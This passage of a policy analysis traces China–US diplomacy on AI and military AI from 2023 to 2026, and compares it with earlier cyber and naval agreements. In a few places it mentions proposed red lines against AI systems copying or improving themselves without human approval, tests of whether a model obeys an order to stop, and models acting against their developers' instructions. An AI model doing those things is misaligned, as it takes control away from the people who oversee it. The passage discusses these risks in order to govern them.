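| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others' AI development; wants wide participation | More information exchange and technological cooperation among all countries | One sentence |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | UN as the main channel, in a point on digital governance | Sharing of information on safety risks; mutual recognition of safety assessments | Not mentioned |
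| Global Governance Initiative, as Shen Jian applied it in 2026 | A framework with universal participation | Multilateral consultations | Main subject of the speech |
| Arms control white paper, 2025 | Rejects attempts to replace the UN platform and rules made by blocs | Bilateral and multilateral exchanges on arms control | A section of its own |
| WAICO agreement, 2026, from official and RCC summaries | None | International cooperation on AI in general | No military task listed |

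Only the white paper explicitly supports bilateral exchange on arms control, and it does not link that support to AI or the United States. The passages encouraging exchange in the Initiative and the Action Plan do not specify how many countries should take part, so they neither rule out bilateral talks nor commit China to them.

The effect of the restrictions would depend on what Washington proposed. A direct line for officers to report that an AI system had malfunctioned, for example, would set no rules for third countries and would not take over any work from the UN. China could even present it as an example of the information sharing and emergency response that the Action Plan recommends for AI safety, although that passage does not mention the military.

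A workshop on testing would be harder to arrange. The two militaries might compare how they check what a drone does after it loses satellite navigation. No passage on forums rules this out, and in its 2022 paper on autonomous weapons China suggested exchanging practices for reducing risk. The difficulty would be that China prefers openness about intentions to openness about capabilities. Moving the workshop to Geneva would make that worse, because more foreign officers would attend.

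A joint code of conduct that other states were expected to adopt would be the easiest proposal for Beijing to reject using its own past statements. The United States and China would be writing rules for other states without the universal participation that Shen asked for, and China could call this an attempt to replace the UN platform. The two governments could reduce the problem by submitting their text to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva as a working paper, which other states would be free to change.

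China and the United States could also limit themselves to a statement about their own conduct. The five nuclear powers did this in January 2022, when they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They did not wait for a UN negotiation or ask other governments to sign. China lists the statement among its achievements in arms control.

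## Direct talks between Beijing and Washington, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, a month after announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping agreed to hold bilateral talks on AI with the United States. The two governments have since discussed AI at a meeting in Geneva, at several summits and during trade negotiations, with long gaps in between.

The table places each result on the four-level scale: shared principles (1), contact during incidents (2), procedures for testing and legal review (3), and technical methods or data (4).

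| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Level | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit in Woodside, California | Agreement to hold government talks | None yet | Not mentioned |
| May 2024 | Government talks in Geneva | Each side explained how it approaches AI risk | Just short of 1 | Not mentioned |
| November 2024 | Summit in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | 1 | Yes |
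| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | Agreement to start new AI safety talks | None yet | No public detail |
| September 2026 | Trade consultations in the United States | First AI dialogue under the trade mechanism | Unclear | No public detail |
| September 2026 | State visit to Washington | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | 2, agreed but not known to be working | Not mentioned |
| November 2026 | Summit in Shenzhen | An understanding that humans take part in military decisions | 1, if China confirms it | Yes, but only in the American account |

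### A promise in California and a meeting in Geneva

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that they would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such promise. The White House said the two leaders wanted to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and China listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. It is unclear whether either side had seriously proposed the pledge on weapons, so its absence is not evidence that China wanted to leave the subject to the UN.

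The first AI meeting took six months to arrange. In January 2024, US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Bangkok to hold it that spring, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. American officials told reporters beforehand that they did not expect any agreements, that the talks were not about technical cooperation, and that American controls on technology exports were not negotiable. The United States had therefore already ruled out the fourth level of exchange.

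Each government published its own account. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. It said the US side had stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and for a global consensus on that basis, had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", and wanted to keep lines of communication open.

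China described the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive, and said both sides recognized that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. It complained about American restrictions on Chinese AI, on which it had stated a "stern position". China also called for the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, and in the same sentence said it was willing to work with the international community, "including the US side", on a framework and standards with broad support.

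China brought up the UN in its first government meeting on AI with the United States, but did not treat it as a reason to avoid the meeting. It wanted global standards to have wide support, a mild form of channelling that would make it hard for two countries to write them alone. In its own account, Washington also called for a global consensus, but did not say that the UN was the place to build it.

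Neither government mentioned weapons or armed forces in its account of the meeting, though the delegations may have discussed them, since each side chose what to publish. On the public record, the meeting falls just short of the first level, because the two sides explained their principles to each other but did not adopt any together.

China and the United States never held a second round of their AI dialogue under Biden. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, China said it would take place at an appropriate time. China had suspended separate arms control consultations a month earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but it did not publicly cancel the AI dialogue or say that the UN had made it unnecessary.

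### Human control of nuclear decisions

The clearest result on military AI began with an American request on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting. State Department official Paul Dean said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to having only humans, never AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

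China made a version of that statement six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly. Both governments published these points.

The second half of the statement resembles the one sentence on military AI in China's 2023 Initiative. The Americans got the commitment on nuclear weapons they had asked for, and including general language close to China's own may have made the statement easier for Beijing to accept. However, the words are vague enough that diplomats could have arrived at them independently.

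Lima is the best available test of whether Beijing's preference for UN forums rules out bilateral commitments. The United States had publicly made a specific proposal on military AI, and Beijing could have replied that such a promise belonged at the UN. Instead, it made the promise directly to Washington. The White House presented what the leaders agreed on AI as building on both the AI dialogue and the two countries' support for each other's General Assembly resolutions. At least in this case, work at the UN and bilateral talks reinforced each other.

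Neither government gave up much by making this promise. China has long pledged that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and it is hard to imagine either leader wanting to give a computer authority to launch them. The statement does not define human control, provide a way to check compliance or commit the two sides to further meetings. If an AI system classified a radar signal as an incoming missile and recommended immediate retaliation, a president who accepted the recommendation after ninety seconds would have made the decision. That would satisfy the statement, though it is doubtful how much control the president would have had.

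A level 1 statement can still be useful if it gives officials a reason to discuss such cases. After Lima, for example, experts could have compared how much time and information a leader needs for a real decision. There appears to be no public record that they did. Biden left office two months after Lima, and because the statement was political, it did not oblige the next administration to continue the discussion.

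### Unofficial talks

By then, experts outside government had been discussing military AI for years. Diplomats call such meetings track 2 and official talks track 1. The best-known series began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides at the start.

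Allen and Fu published paired essays about the talks in Noema magazine in 2020. The ideas they discussed included putting some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and keeping humans in charge of how armed forces use these weapons. The two institutions later produced a joint glossary of AI terms.

Five years of meetings produced a glossary, which an incident line needs. If a Chinese officer reports that the navy has "lost control" of a drone, the American on the other end must know whether the radio link has failed or the drone is receiving commands but not following them. If the link has failed, the drone may fly home, but if it is not following commands, nobody can be sure what it will do. Governments can borrow such definitions without negotiating them from scratch, and can quietly drop them if they prove awkward.

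People close to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks have linked them to the Lima statement. The talks may well have helped, because Fu and several of the Americans knew the officials who handled these questions. But the State Department had also made its request openly, so China did not need an unofficial channel to learn what Washington wanted. Outsiders cannot tell how much the talks contributed.

Other unofficial meetings have dealt mainly with civilian AI. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organization, arranged these meetings. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing proposed red lines for advanced AI. These included that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that no system should help people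 build weapons of mass destruction. The red line on weapons concerns information that people might get from a civilian model rather than military use of AI.

Unofficial talks can reach the third level more easily than official ones. Two retired officers can work through an imaginary case and explain how they would have tested the drone involved, without revealing any real test. But neither can promise that their country's armed forces will do the same, which limits what the talks can achieve. Chinese participants from state universities are unlikely to stray far from official policy, so if they tolerate a proposal, their government may at least consider it.

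In October 2026, Brookings hosted a discussion of practical steps for the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### AI on the trade agenda

The two governments held no official AI dialogue in Trump's first year back in office. In 2025 they dealt mostly with tariffs, chips and rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the countries could work together, but the two leaders did not announce any AI talks.

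China and the United States agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). The former American officials whom Chow interviewed favored the talks partly for the insight they would give Washington into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument was probably a good way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also give a Chinese general a reason to keep test results out of the talks, whichever forum hosted them.

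The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, which the United States hosted. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during the consultations. According to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the session was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The ministry also listed agreements on matters such as tariffs, a trade council and an investment council, but did not say what the officials discussed about AI.

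US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that, in talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. On 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had agreed, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). The commerce ministry's briefing that day, as Global Times reported it, did not mention a hotline. China published a confirmation two days later, at the end of Xi's state visit.

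Diplomats and security officials conducted the 2024 talks, but Bessent and He were mainly responsible for the economy. Trade talks were a practical choice because they were already under way and senior officials on both sides knew each other, though they are less suited to discussing how a navy tests its drones. If military AI received little attention in September, the choice of negotiators may explain this better than anything China has said about the UN.

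### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published a fact sheet on the state visit late on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese government published its text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are almost the same and differ mostly in single words.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
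|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
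| Weapons or armed forces | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system that far surpasses human abilities. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Beijing kept "AI" in its text. The difference would matter only if someone took the American name literally. The software that steers a patrol drone is AI but not superintelligent, so a literal reader might conclude that its failure was not an "SI incident".

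Both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the session during the trade talks as the first. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also referred to a "next round".

The agreement neither includes nor excludes military AI. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover a missile that chooses its own target, and the two governments did not limit the incidents to civilian ones. But they dealt with military contacts in a separate part of the agreement, where they planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article describes the Chinese statement as giving few details and does not connect the memorandum with AI.

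This leaves the two governments without a suitable line for military AI incidents. Suppose a Chinese surveillance drone over the South China Sea misreads its position, and its software steers it towards an American destroyer. Officials in Beijing want to tell Washington within minutes that this is a fault. They could treat it as an AI incident and call whoever answers the new channel, perhaps someone at the US Treasury who has no contact with the ship. Or they could use a military line and reach an officer who can warn the captain but has no agreed procedure for software failures. The two governments could solve this by linking the lines or stating which to use first, but they have not said publicly that they will do either.

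The incident channel is the first result of these talks at the second level. China accepted it without any UN body's approval or participation, which is hard to reconcile with exclusion. It is less clear whether this supports channelling or separate tracks, because the channel has little to do with the UN's role.

### The question of 28 September

On the Monday after the visit, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the apparent contradiction. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) has the fullest version of the exchange, in Chinese.

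The reporter cited the summit's agreement on a dialogue and a channel for AI emergencies. Until the recent founding of its international AI organization, the reporter said, China had always supported multilateral cooperation and a comprehensive approach, with ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control. The United States, by the reporter's account, preferred an approach limited to AI safety and warnings between particular parties, and the new mechanism seemed closer to that. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position on international AI governance, and whether a bilateral mechanism was enough to serve as a framework for governing AI worldwide.

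Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered neither question with a yes or no. Guo said that China had always taken part in global AI governance constructively and responsibly and had kept contributing Chinese solutions. Guo added that China had consistently held that the UN should be the main channel and that countries should build a fair and equitable system of global AI governance.

Guo also said that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo called this an "important pathway" to AI that does good and benefits everyone, and an inherent part of the "constructive China–US relationship of strategic stability". Xi and Trump had adopted that formula, based on respect, fairness and reciprocity,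 for relations between their countries.

Guo's reply implies that China has not changed its position and that two countries alone cannot provide the global framework, since the UN remains the main channel. In Guo's account, countries build a system of governance at the UN, while the dialogue with Washington is for "communication and exchanges". Guo also described the dialogue as a way to make AI better for the whole world, not only for the two countries.

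Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) shortened the offer to "the intergovernmental dialogue channel on AI" and left out "and other channels". The longer version matches the Chinese original. It would allow for a military channel as well as the dialogue, but "and other channels" is a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy, so it is weak evidence of a plan to create one.

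The answer contained little new. China had already used the phrase "main channel" in its account of the Geneva meeting in May 2024, when it was also talking to the United States. Bilateral talks were nearly as old as the Initiative, so they were not the departure for Beijing that the reporter had assumed. The phrase stayed the same while the talks began, stopped for more than two years and resumed, so it can hardly explain their timing.

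The exchange shows that a Chinese official could defend both the UN's role and a direct channel to Washington in the same answer, without treating either as an exception. But it was about AI governance in general, and neither the reporter nor Guo mentioned weapons, so it does not show that Beijing would welcome detailed bilateral talks on military AI.

### Plans for the November round

The clearest Chinese description of what should happen next came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. It also set out three directions for the talks.

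1. **Grading risks.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control.
2. **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what follows if it fails to report.
3. **A wider conversation.** They would place AI governance within broader exchanges between China and the United States, in which China takes a full part and more countries can make themselves heard.

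Anyone trying to set up a hotline would think of the first two. Without a common scale, one side might call about every chatbot failure while the other waited for a catastrophe. The second is also surprisingly demanding, because Yuyuan Tantian wanted deadlines and some consequence for silence, while a voluntary line requires only a phone number and someone to answer. It also argued that reports would build up a record of cases that could teach both countries how risks develop. A shared record of failures belongs to the fourth level, though this one would cover failures of civilian models.

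The third direction comes closest to China's position at the UN. Yuyuan Tantian framed it as a matter of exchanges between the two countries, but its call to include other countries' voices also appears in China's global plans. If Chinese negotiators proposed it, that would be channelling in practice. However, the article is not an official statement, and this was the shortest and vaguest of its three points.

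In New York on 10 November, Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue. Its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides were still setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

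Exchanging ways to test models would be the third level of exchange, though the tests would be for commercial systems, not weapons. Some of the methods could be useful for both. For example, an engineer who knows how to check whether a model follows an order to stop could apply the same idea to a military planning system. Armed forces would still have to run the tests themselves, under conditions such as jamming and deception that a company has less reason to consider.

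The two agendas overlapped a fair amount. Both included incidents, and the Chinese interest in grading risks would fit easily into an American discussion of testing. Bessent did not call for a UN role, and neither agenda mentioned autonomous weapons. Both sides seem to have been thinking of the large models that companies build, which might help a hacker or act against their developers' instructions.

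A few days later, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A warning is of little use if the recipient doesn't know whether to expect a technical explanation or a promise to shut the system down. In a military incident, somebody would also have to decide whether ships and aircraft should keep their distance while engineers looked for the fault.

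### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Cooperation on AI had been discussed as a possible result for at least a month, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, but the leaders still met and discussed AI.

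Trump told NBC that he and China's leader had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump spoke out against strong regulation of AI the same day.

Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day, after returning to Washington. He said both presidents had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the trip's major achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

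Bessent described the principle in three ways that differ in meaning. The broadest version was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

The radar-hunting munition from the Geneva talks, which selects and attacks its target without an operator's approval, illustrates the difference. Under the broadest version, choosing the radar is a military decision, so a human would have to take part in it somehow. Someone could argue that launching the munition is involvement enough, but the word "always" would then mean little. Under the narrowest version, the munition is clearly acceptable, since a single drone strike is not a major operation. Even an attack with five hundred such drones would be allowed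 if a general ordered it. The only thing this version certainly forbids is a machine starting a large attack on its own.

If the leaders agreed on the narrowest version, their agreement would be somewhat broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also require very little of either military, since both governments already hold humans responsible for the use of force. The claim is therefore plausible in substance, because Xi could have agreed without giving up any weapon that China is known to want.

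The Chinese account does not confirm it, however. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has nearly the same sentence. Neither mentions military decisions or weapons, and both present the sentence as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two presidents.

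The Chinese version also quotes Trump as wanting more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", which the English version leaves out. Xinhua kept Trump's term when reporting his remarks and used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's, so the two sides had still not agreed on a name for the subject of their dialogue.

The difference over military decisions has several possible explanations. Bessent may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to the armed forces, where it would matter most. Or the presidents may have discussed military AI directly, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish a commitment that critics could hold it to. Readouts are also selective, and China had many other subjects to cover, including Taiwan and telephone fraud. But China published the nuclear principle after Lima, and could easily have published this one too.

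Only the American account therefore supports counting the understanding as the first level. It would become a fully shared principle if a Chinese official repeated it, or if it appeared in the action plan for relations that the presidents agreed to draw up. The two governments would also need to choose between the wordings "any" decision and a "major" operation, because an army could comply with one and violate the other.

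Neither account suggests that the UN was an obstacle in Shenzhen. The CCW conference in Geneva adopted its mandate on autonomous weapons two days later, and neither government is known to have connected the two meetings. If Beijing had wanted to correct Bessent, that would have been an obvious moment to say that limits on military AI should come from Geneva.

### No sign of the November round

By the end of November 2026, neither government had announced that the promised round of the China–US AI Dialogue had taken place.

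Beijing had avoided giving a date from early on. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese business publication Caixin said in a caption that the next dialogue was scheduled for that month. The caption accompanied an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the two countries next discuss the steps developers must take before releasing a system.

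The leaders' conversation might count as the exchange both governments had promised. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and the White House had promised only an "exchange" by November. But Caixin did not treat the conversation as that exchange, and the presidents spoke for only a few minutes, which could hardly have covered risk grades, reporting deadlines and test methods. Officials may also have met quietly in Shenzhen or elsewhere, but if so, they have not disclosed what they decided.

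There is no evidence that Beijing held up the round because it preferred the UN. Neither government has publicly explained the delay, and ordinary causes, such as a crowded summit agenda or trouble agreeing on who should attend, would be enough to explain it. The new chip restrictions could also have contributed, although no official has said so on the record.

The missing round of the dialogue matters most for the incident channel. In November, Bessent still described the channel as under construction, and the two sides had left the practical questions to be settled in the dialogue. Until those questions are answered, an official who learns that a military drone has gone astray has an agreement in principle but no publicly known number to call. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

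## Earlier cases in cyber, naval and space security

Beijing and Washington had arranged emergency lines before the AI incident channel. Their defense ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, and the two governments planned a hotline for cybercrime cases in 2015. China also argued for UN rules on cyber and space security, so these earlier cases show whether that position kept it from dealing directly with the United States. Encounters between ships and aircraft are slightly different because most of the rules already existed in multilateral treaties, and the two militaries only had to agree on how to apply them to each other.

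### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

In January 2015, China, Russia and four Central Asian states sent the UN a revised code of conduct for information security. In July, a UN expert group that included China and the United States agreed on a report about responsible state behavior online. Xi Jinping reached a separate cyber agreement with President Barack Obama during a state visit to Washington in September.

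Both leaders promised that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage, according to Jones Day's *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge* (2015). The promise covers only theft meant to benefit companies. A Chinese official who stole a turbine design and passed it to a manufacturer would break it, but one who stole warship plans for the navy would not, and neither would an American agency that read a Chinese ministry's emails.

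The remaining terms dealt with everyday cooperation. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reprints the clauses on investigating cybercrime, collecting electronic evidence and stopping malicious activity from each country's territory, all within the limits of national law. Ministers would meet twice a year to review "the timeliness and quality of responses" to requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone* (2015) compares the planned hotline to the one Washington and Moscow had for nuclear weapons, though the new hotline had the more modest stated purpose of handling requests for help that ran into trouble.

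The White House fact sheet on the agreement referred to the UN expert group's July report, according to Conventus Law (2015), and the two governments also promised to promote norms of state behavior in the wider international community. The UN report had no rule against stealing trade secrets for companies, but the bilateral agreement did. China had evidently not insisted that the UN write the rule first, since it accepted the rule in the bilateral agreement and again in November 2015, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, adopted much the same promise.

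American pressure helped produce the agreement. After the talks, Obama said he was prepared to impose sanctions on cyber criminals (Lincoln Daily News, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). The wording also made agreement easier. China publicly denied stealing trade secrets (Los Angeles Times, 2015), so it could promise not to steal them without admitting anything. The United States said it did not spy for its companies, and it kept the right to spy for other purposes.

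The evidence on compliance is mixed. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Their intrusions into company networks had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought Xi's military reforms and American pressure had contributed to the decline. The agreement may have reinforced a change already under way, and some of the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect.

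In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese citizens over a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials called the hacking a breach of the 2015 promise. China denied the accusation.

The meetings had also stopped by then. Ministers met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. The first Trump administration replaced their dialogue with one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then seems to have lapsed as trade relations worsened. Neither government formally withdrew the promise.

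This history is hard to reconcile with exclusion. China campaigned for its code at the UN and made a bilateral commitment on a closely related subject in the same year. It had broken off an earlier bilateral working group on cyber issues in May 2014, but it did so because the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. The reference to the UN report is a small sign of channelling. The idea of separate tracks explains more, since the talks began under threat of sanctions and faded when relations deteriorated, while China's support for UN rules continued throughout.

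### Rules for ships and aircraft

In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. In August 2014 another Chinese fighter flew very close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft in the same region and rolled to show its weapons. According to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, the second incident led to eight weeks of negotiations, including five weeklong meetings between working groups of military officials. The negotiations produced two memoranda of understanding in November 2014. Xi had suggested such confidence-building measures to Obama in 2013.

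One memorandum covers notification of major military activities, and the other sets rules of behavior for encounters at sea and in the air. In 2015 the two sides added an annex on crisis calls to the first and an annex on air encounters to the second.

| Part | What the two militaries agreed to do | Timing or distance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy notification | Brief each other on white papers, strategies and similar announcements | Before or at the time of publication, where appropriate |
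| Exercise observation | Invite the other side's observers | Written invitation at least eight weeks ahead |
| Crisis calls | Use the Defense Telephone Link between the ministries | Answer within 24 hours; complete the call preferably within 48 |
| Ship encounters | Apply existing rules on collisions and unplanned encounters | As in those rules |
| Air encounters | Interceptor keeps a safe separation; intercepted aircraft avoids reckless maneuvers | No fixed distance |

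The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) makes participation voluntary. Either side can end the arrangement by written notice, and neither should pass on what it learns without the other's written consent. Officers at about the rank of colonel review the year's notifications at an annual meeting. The policy annex lets one side ask to meet the principal authors of a document, which would be a convenient way to ask a Chinese officer what a white paper means by a "risk response mechanism" for military AI.

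The air annex is more concrete. Glaser's *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (2015) explains that pilots should identify themselves, announce their intended maneuvers and speak English on international distress frequencies. They should not approach at an uncontrolled speed, use lasers in ways that could hurt people, or interfere with aircraft taking off from the other side's ships. However, *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (The Diplomat, 2015) points out that the parties follow the rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Glaser adds that the annex did not cover emergency landings, and that the two air forces had no plans to practice the procedures together, although the navies had practiced theirs.

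These agreements were possible partly because they did not try to settle the underlying dispute. China raised American surveillance flights during the talks, and the Pentagon replied that the flights would continue, according to Lincoln Daily News. The governments could agree on a rule about how far apart two aircraft should fly without agreeing on whether the American one should be there.

The encounter rules also drew on multilateral texts. The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) refers to the UN law of the sea, the convention on collisions at sea, the civil aviation convention and a code for unplanned encounters that Pacific navies had developed. CSIS's *In Confidence* explains that the United States preferred to apply existing international agreements instead of writing a new binding one, so these references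 do not show channelling by China.

Some American lawyers thought that even this went too far. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, argued that the air rules weakened binding duties by repeating them with the word "should". They also argued that a bilateral text let China present violations of universal rules as an honest disagreement between two countries, and they believed China had wanted the deal as a symbol of great-power status. If they were right, Beijing saw an advantage in dealing with Washington alone, while American critics of the deal defended multilateral rules.

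Their legal objection is reasonable, but a fighter pilot with a few seconds to react is unlikely to work out what the civil aviation convention requires. A short list of agreed signals and forbidden maneuvers can help, even if it adds nothing to the law.

### What the military channels have done in practice

Outsiders can learn little about how the two militaries use the memoranda, because the notifications are voluntary and confidential. CSIS concluded that a publicized near miss would show the rules had failed, but that successes would mostly go unreported.

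Such a failure occurred within a year of the air annex, when Chinese aircraft came within 50 feet of an American plane in 2016 and forced it to descend, according to the Lowy Institute. One known use of the notification memorandum was a video meeting in November 2021, in which officials from both countries discussed the Pentagon's annual report on China's military (U.S. Department of Defense, *U.S. and PRC Hold Working Level Meeting on DoD 2021 Annual Report*, 2021).

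The two governments created their main forum for discussing encounters, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in 1998, before the memoranda. Glaser considers it to have been nearly dead until Xi took power. China suspended the talks in 2022 over Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. They have continued since the change of administration in Washington. In November 2025 officers reviewed "typical cases of encounters at sea and in the air", according to Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). They met again in Honolulu in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

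The Shanghai meeting shows that military safety talks were under way in the same month that the AI dialogue failed to take place. The military talks had a fixed yearly schedule, known participants and an agenda set at the previous meeting, all of which the AI dialogue still lacked.

Crisis calls have a weaker record. In the text that the USC US-China Institute reproduces, a ministry proposes a call in writing, naming the caller, the person it wants to reach, the reason and an alternative time. It normally gives 48 hours' notice. It can skip the notice in a crisis, but the only deadline for a reply is still 24 hours. That procedure is too slow to prevent a collision if a drone is ten minutes away from a destroyer, though it can help to explain one afterwards.

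In February 2023, an uncrewed Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February, and the Pentagon asked the same day for a secure call between the two defense ministers. China declined, saying later that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for talks. An AI incident line would be meant for situations much like this one. The obstacle to the call was anger over the shootdown, and nobody in Beijing suggested that the call belonged at the UN.

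The two sides also could not agree to include some subjects. According to CSIS, Washington wanted notice of missile launches, some Chinese officers said privately that they wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan, and each side found the other's request unacceptable. China did not prefer a multilateral arrangement for missiles either. It has a bilateral agreement on launches with Russia but has stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with 145 subscribing states that includes launch notices, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026).

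The talks on ships and aircraft therefore provide the clearest support for separate tracks. They stopped over Taiwan and restarted when relations improved, and the choice of forum does not appear to have affected either decision. They also reached the second level of safety exchange and partly reached the third, because the officers compared how their crews applied shared procedures.

### Weapons in space

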